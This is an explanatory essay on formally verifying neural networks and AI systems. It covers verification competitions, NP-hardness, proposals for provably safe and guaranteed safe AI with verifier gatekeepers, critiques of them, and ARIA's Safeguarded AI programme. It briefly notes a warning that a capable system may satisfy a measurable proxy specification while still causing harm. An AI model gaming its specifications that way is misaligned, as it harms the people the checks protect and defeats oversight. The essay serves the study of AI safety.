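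Incompleteness therefore does not prevent us from answering questions like this, which are also sentences of Tarski's decidable theory of the real numbers. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it does not apply to one fixed network. Some networks use smooth units that involve exponentials, which Tarski's theory lacks, but we can still prove upper and lower bounds on their outputs. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. A network with 300 ReLUs is tiny by current standards, but it has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, far too many to check one by one.

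### Bounds and splitting

Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. Consider the network

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

for inputs from 0 to 1. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit is off and f(x) = x. If x is larger, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So f ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is never negative.

The simplest tools do not work this out. They calculate the range of each unit separately and then combine the ranges:

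| Inputs | relu(x) | relu(x − 0.5) | Bounds on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The bounds in the first row are correct but too loose to prove that f is never negative. The lower bound of −0.5 combines the first unit's smallest value, at x = 0, with the second unit's largest value, at x = 1. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 solves the problem because the second and third rows together cover every input, and neither allows a negative output.

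The upper bound is still 1. Cutting the right half into pieces of width w lowers it to 0.5 + w, so 50 pieces give a bound of 0.51, but no number of pieces gives 0.5. A tool that tracks formulas instead of ranges can immediately prove that f is at most 0.5, because x cancels in x − (x − 0.5).

Modern tools combine bounding with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network's output with linear formulas and splits the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. Splitting every input is impractical for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give more than 10⁹²⁴ cases. It is usually better to split on whether a particular unit is on or off, because many units never switch within the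 range of inputs under study and so don't need to be split. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks rewritten into equivalent ones whose units switch more often, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Why some cases must be hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

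A benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how a network can encode a hard logic puzzle. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds, for example "a or c or not b". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. One can build such a network as follows:

1. For the clause above, include the unit relu(b − a − c). If all the inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when b is true and a and c are false, which is the only way to violate the clause. Otherwise it outputs 0.
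2. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
3. For each variable a, add relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) to the second output. This is 0 if a is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

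Like the undecidability results, this result concerns the worst case, so a network trained to recognise road signs may be easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

### What current tools can handle

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, compared with eight teams a year earlier, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported. The 2026 problem set contained 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and constants). Some examples are:

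| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets a condition for every aircraft state in a given range |
| Transformer-based image classifiers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the label |
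| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | The output stays close to that of a simple linear formula |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

The collision-avoidance problems were an early test for the field. Verifying them originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. The competition now allows less than two minutes for each problem.

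The largest parameter count makes the tools look more capable than they are, because some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel vary. The designers of the two transformer-based classifiers deliberately kept them small because transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters.

Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. One of these classifiers labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, the tool proved that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

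These proofs are less secure than proofs in Lean. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that others can test, but the competition does not require a proof when a tool reports that a property holds. To discourage wrong answers, the organisers award 10 points for a right answer, deduct 150 for a wrong one, and include problems with well-hidden violations. Claude took about two months to write most of the tool that came second, and independent checks are even more important now that AI writes verifiers too.

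The tools' proofs are also usually about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the boundary of a property may violate it on one system and not on another. So the model differs from the real system even when the "world" is just a computer running the network.

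The gap is wider when a network controls a machine. In one benchmark, the aim is to prove that a certain quantity always falls as a controller flies a four-rotor drone, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction until it comes to rest. So that standard tools could handle the problem, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

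### Guarantees for whole AI systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed making proof the basis of AI safety in general. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary, proof-carrying code. Secure hardware would run only this code. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would likewise operate only with suitable proofs. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

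Most of the deployed systems would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as fast. The plan depends on extracting the algorithm from the network. They hope mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, will make that possible, but concede that a system may need to be as capable as a human to express all its own knowledge as code.

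They also use Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that whatever holds in every model of the axioms has a proof, to argue that only proof is good enough. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. The completeness theorem alone does not support this conclusion. A sentence without a proof fails in some model of the axioms, but that model may be an unintended one with non-standard numbers, as with Con(PA).

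For a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, the conclusion is correct for a simpler reason: one could check every state. But the resulting proof might be far too long for anyone to produce, so failing to find a proof does not mean that an attack exists. The argument also covers only the machine, not the people and things around it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, address the surroundings directly. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They describe a family of approaches in which a safety guarantee has three parts:

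- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of anything the AI system does, in enough detail to express the safety requirements. It must allow for uncertainty, including cases where nobody can assign probabilities. For example, it could list a range of possible human reactions without saying how likely each one is.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
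- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It provides a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier approves each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verifying outputs may be easier than understanding the system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

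Suppose the pressure in a tank must never exceed 100 bar. In the world model, the pressure rises by at most 2 bar a minute while the valve is closed and falls while it is open. The controller reads the pressure once a minute, opens the valve if the reading is 95 bar or more, and closes it when the reading is below 90. If the pressure starts below 95 bar, it never reaches 97, because while the valve is closed the last reading was below 95 and the pressure rises by at most 2 bar before the next one, and once the valve opens the pressure falls.

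This proof is correct, but the tank may still be dangerous. A fire could raise the pressure by 10 bar a minute, which is outside the model. The gauge could stick at 80. The gas that escapes through the valve could be poisonous, which the specification does not cover.

### How precise can a specification of harm be?

A specification like "the pressure never exceeds 100 bar" is easy to write down, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard to specify because whether advice is harmful depends on the person receiving it and on disputed judgements about what counts as harm. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable system may find ways to satisfy it and still cause harm.

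Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can fully capture a concept like harm. Young treats harm as a source of information and concludes that a specification always contains less than all of that information. But information theory guarantees only that a specification cannot contain more than all of it. To show that it must contain less, Young has to assume that the specification leaves some cases open, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

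Young's conclusion is still plausible, but safety does not always require a complete definition of harm. A rule that a robot arm must never move faster than 10 centimetres a second forbids many harmless movements, but it is exact and prevents some kinds of injury. Young recommends such physical limits on speed, force and reach, which work like a circuit breaker and do not depend on the software.

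### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals. His main point was that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a precise symbolic model of the situations that matter most. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance would not fail from bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing. Self-driving cars also come without any proof that they will not crash, despite huge investment in them.

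Biology is harder still. Dickson argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A perfect model would also need data about the starting conditions. Dickson cited a project at Google that had taken years to map about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, noting that a molecule's toxicity cannot be determined from physics alone because it depends on what human cells are like. They suggest inferring such facts from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. This is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on statistical inference as well as proof.

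Dickson also thought the word "guarantee" was too strong. Engineers use models to estimate how often bridges or drones will fail, and call the results estimates. Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would not show that the machine on the laboratory bench matches the one in the proof. Somebody would have to keep inspecting the machine's hardware to establish that.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They point out that if a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of error is one in a thousand at each step, this lower bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps. To raise it to 99%, the chance of error would have to be about one in 100,000 at each step. The formula can be used to calculate how reliable the model must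 be, but one can find ε only by comparing the model with the world.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them.

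### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that we can design both software and physical systems so that their safety can be verified. We therefore don't need to verify software in general, which people often object is impossible because of the halting problem. He added that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering already has models and design rules for building safe systems. His main concern was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example by proving that software has no security holes and that hardware does not leak secret keys.

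This reply works when the designers control everything the safety property refers to. They can build a DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, and prove that its software does so. But they did not design the human body, so they cannot prove in the same way that the machine refuses every sequence that would make people ill.

The two proposals contain claims of both kinds. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as an achievable early goal. But they also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro imagine software that designs only molecules provably safe for humans. Dickson's objections are convincing against the more ambitious claims but do little to weaken the first.

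Proving that a program resists attack is much easier than proving that it never harms another system. For example, a program might send a database server a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. A proof that this cannot happen would have to cover the server's code as well.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build guaranteed safe AI systems through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. His successor, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to have AI do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that would verify what it did. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

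ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed machine learning for the gatekeeper, and moved the £18 million budget to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said AI was advancing faster than he had expected and many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects in areas such as energy networks and supply chains. According to ARIA's mid-2026 programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the first-round projects would continue to their planned end. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

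In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each proof must state its assumptions and what an attacker can do, and a separate team will then try to break into the system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. ARIA acknowledges that attackers will still have other ways in, which need separate defences.

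ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly and political agreement looked unlikely. It did not report that anyone had shown the original goal was impossible. But the programme's new focus is much closer to what Dickson thought formal verification could achieve, and the programme has not produced a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system acting in the physical world. The best precedent for the new focus also involves software. Ammann notes that in an earlier American defence programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

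### How much do the AI-written proofs of 2026 change?

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet verify software automatically, but expected it soon would. The proofs that AI wrote in 2026 about open-source libraries and the Riemann hypothesis show that they were largely right. Finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle for many useful properties of ordinary software.

This also weakens one of Dickson's arguments. He reasoned that proofs about deployed systems would be so valuable that somebody would already have produced them if they were practical. For software, such proofs were missing mainly because experts were scarce and expensive, and AI has greatly reduced that cost. Dickson also expected major help from AI to come only with superintelligence, if at all, but it arrived for software verification within about two years.

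His central objection still stands. He had accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought the harder problems were modelling the world and writing specifications. AI can help with these too, for example by suggesting a specification and looking for cases where that specification is wrong. But AI systems have improved so fast at proof partly because they can use a kernel to check immediately whether a proof is correct. Nothing comparable exists for a model of a virus or an economy. To find errors in such a model, people must make measurements, which can take years and may miss the rare cases that matter most.

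Ammann concludes from this that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions are increasingly what people still have to trust. Her programme is therefore also funding tools that help people write and audit them, and detect when a running system no longer matches its model.

### Three kinds of obstacle

The difficulties in this area differ in kind, and a method that overcomes one may do nothing about another:

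| Kind of obstacle | Examples | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | No algorithm decides the safety of every program; a proof system cannot establish its own consistency | Accept only systems that come with proofs; assume a stronger theory |
| Computational | A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns; verifiers run out of time | Better bounds and search; networks designed to be easy to verify |
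| Fit between specification, model and world | Fire near the tank; a stuck gauge; a harmful sequence that is not on the list | Measurement, physical inspection, monitoring and cautious assumptions |

The logical obstacles affect these proposals least, because both already require a proof for each system or action. The computational obstacles are serious for large neural networks, but better algorithms and hardware can reduce them. Poor fit is the most serious obstacle for systems that act among people, because checking that a proof is valid does not show whether its assumptions are true.

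Improving the fit often makes the other problems worse. A more detailed world model takes longer to verify, while a more cautious one can be simple but restricts what the system may do. To allow for a fire near the tank, the designers could assume that the pressure may rise by 10 bar a minute instead of 2. If the open valve can still bring the pressure down, the proof works again, but the controller must now open the valve at 90 bar instead of 95, so the tank holds less gas even when there is no fire.
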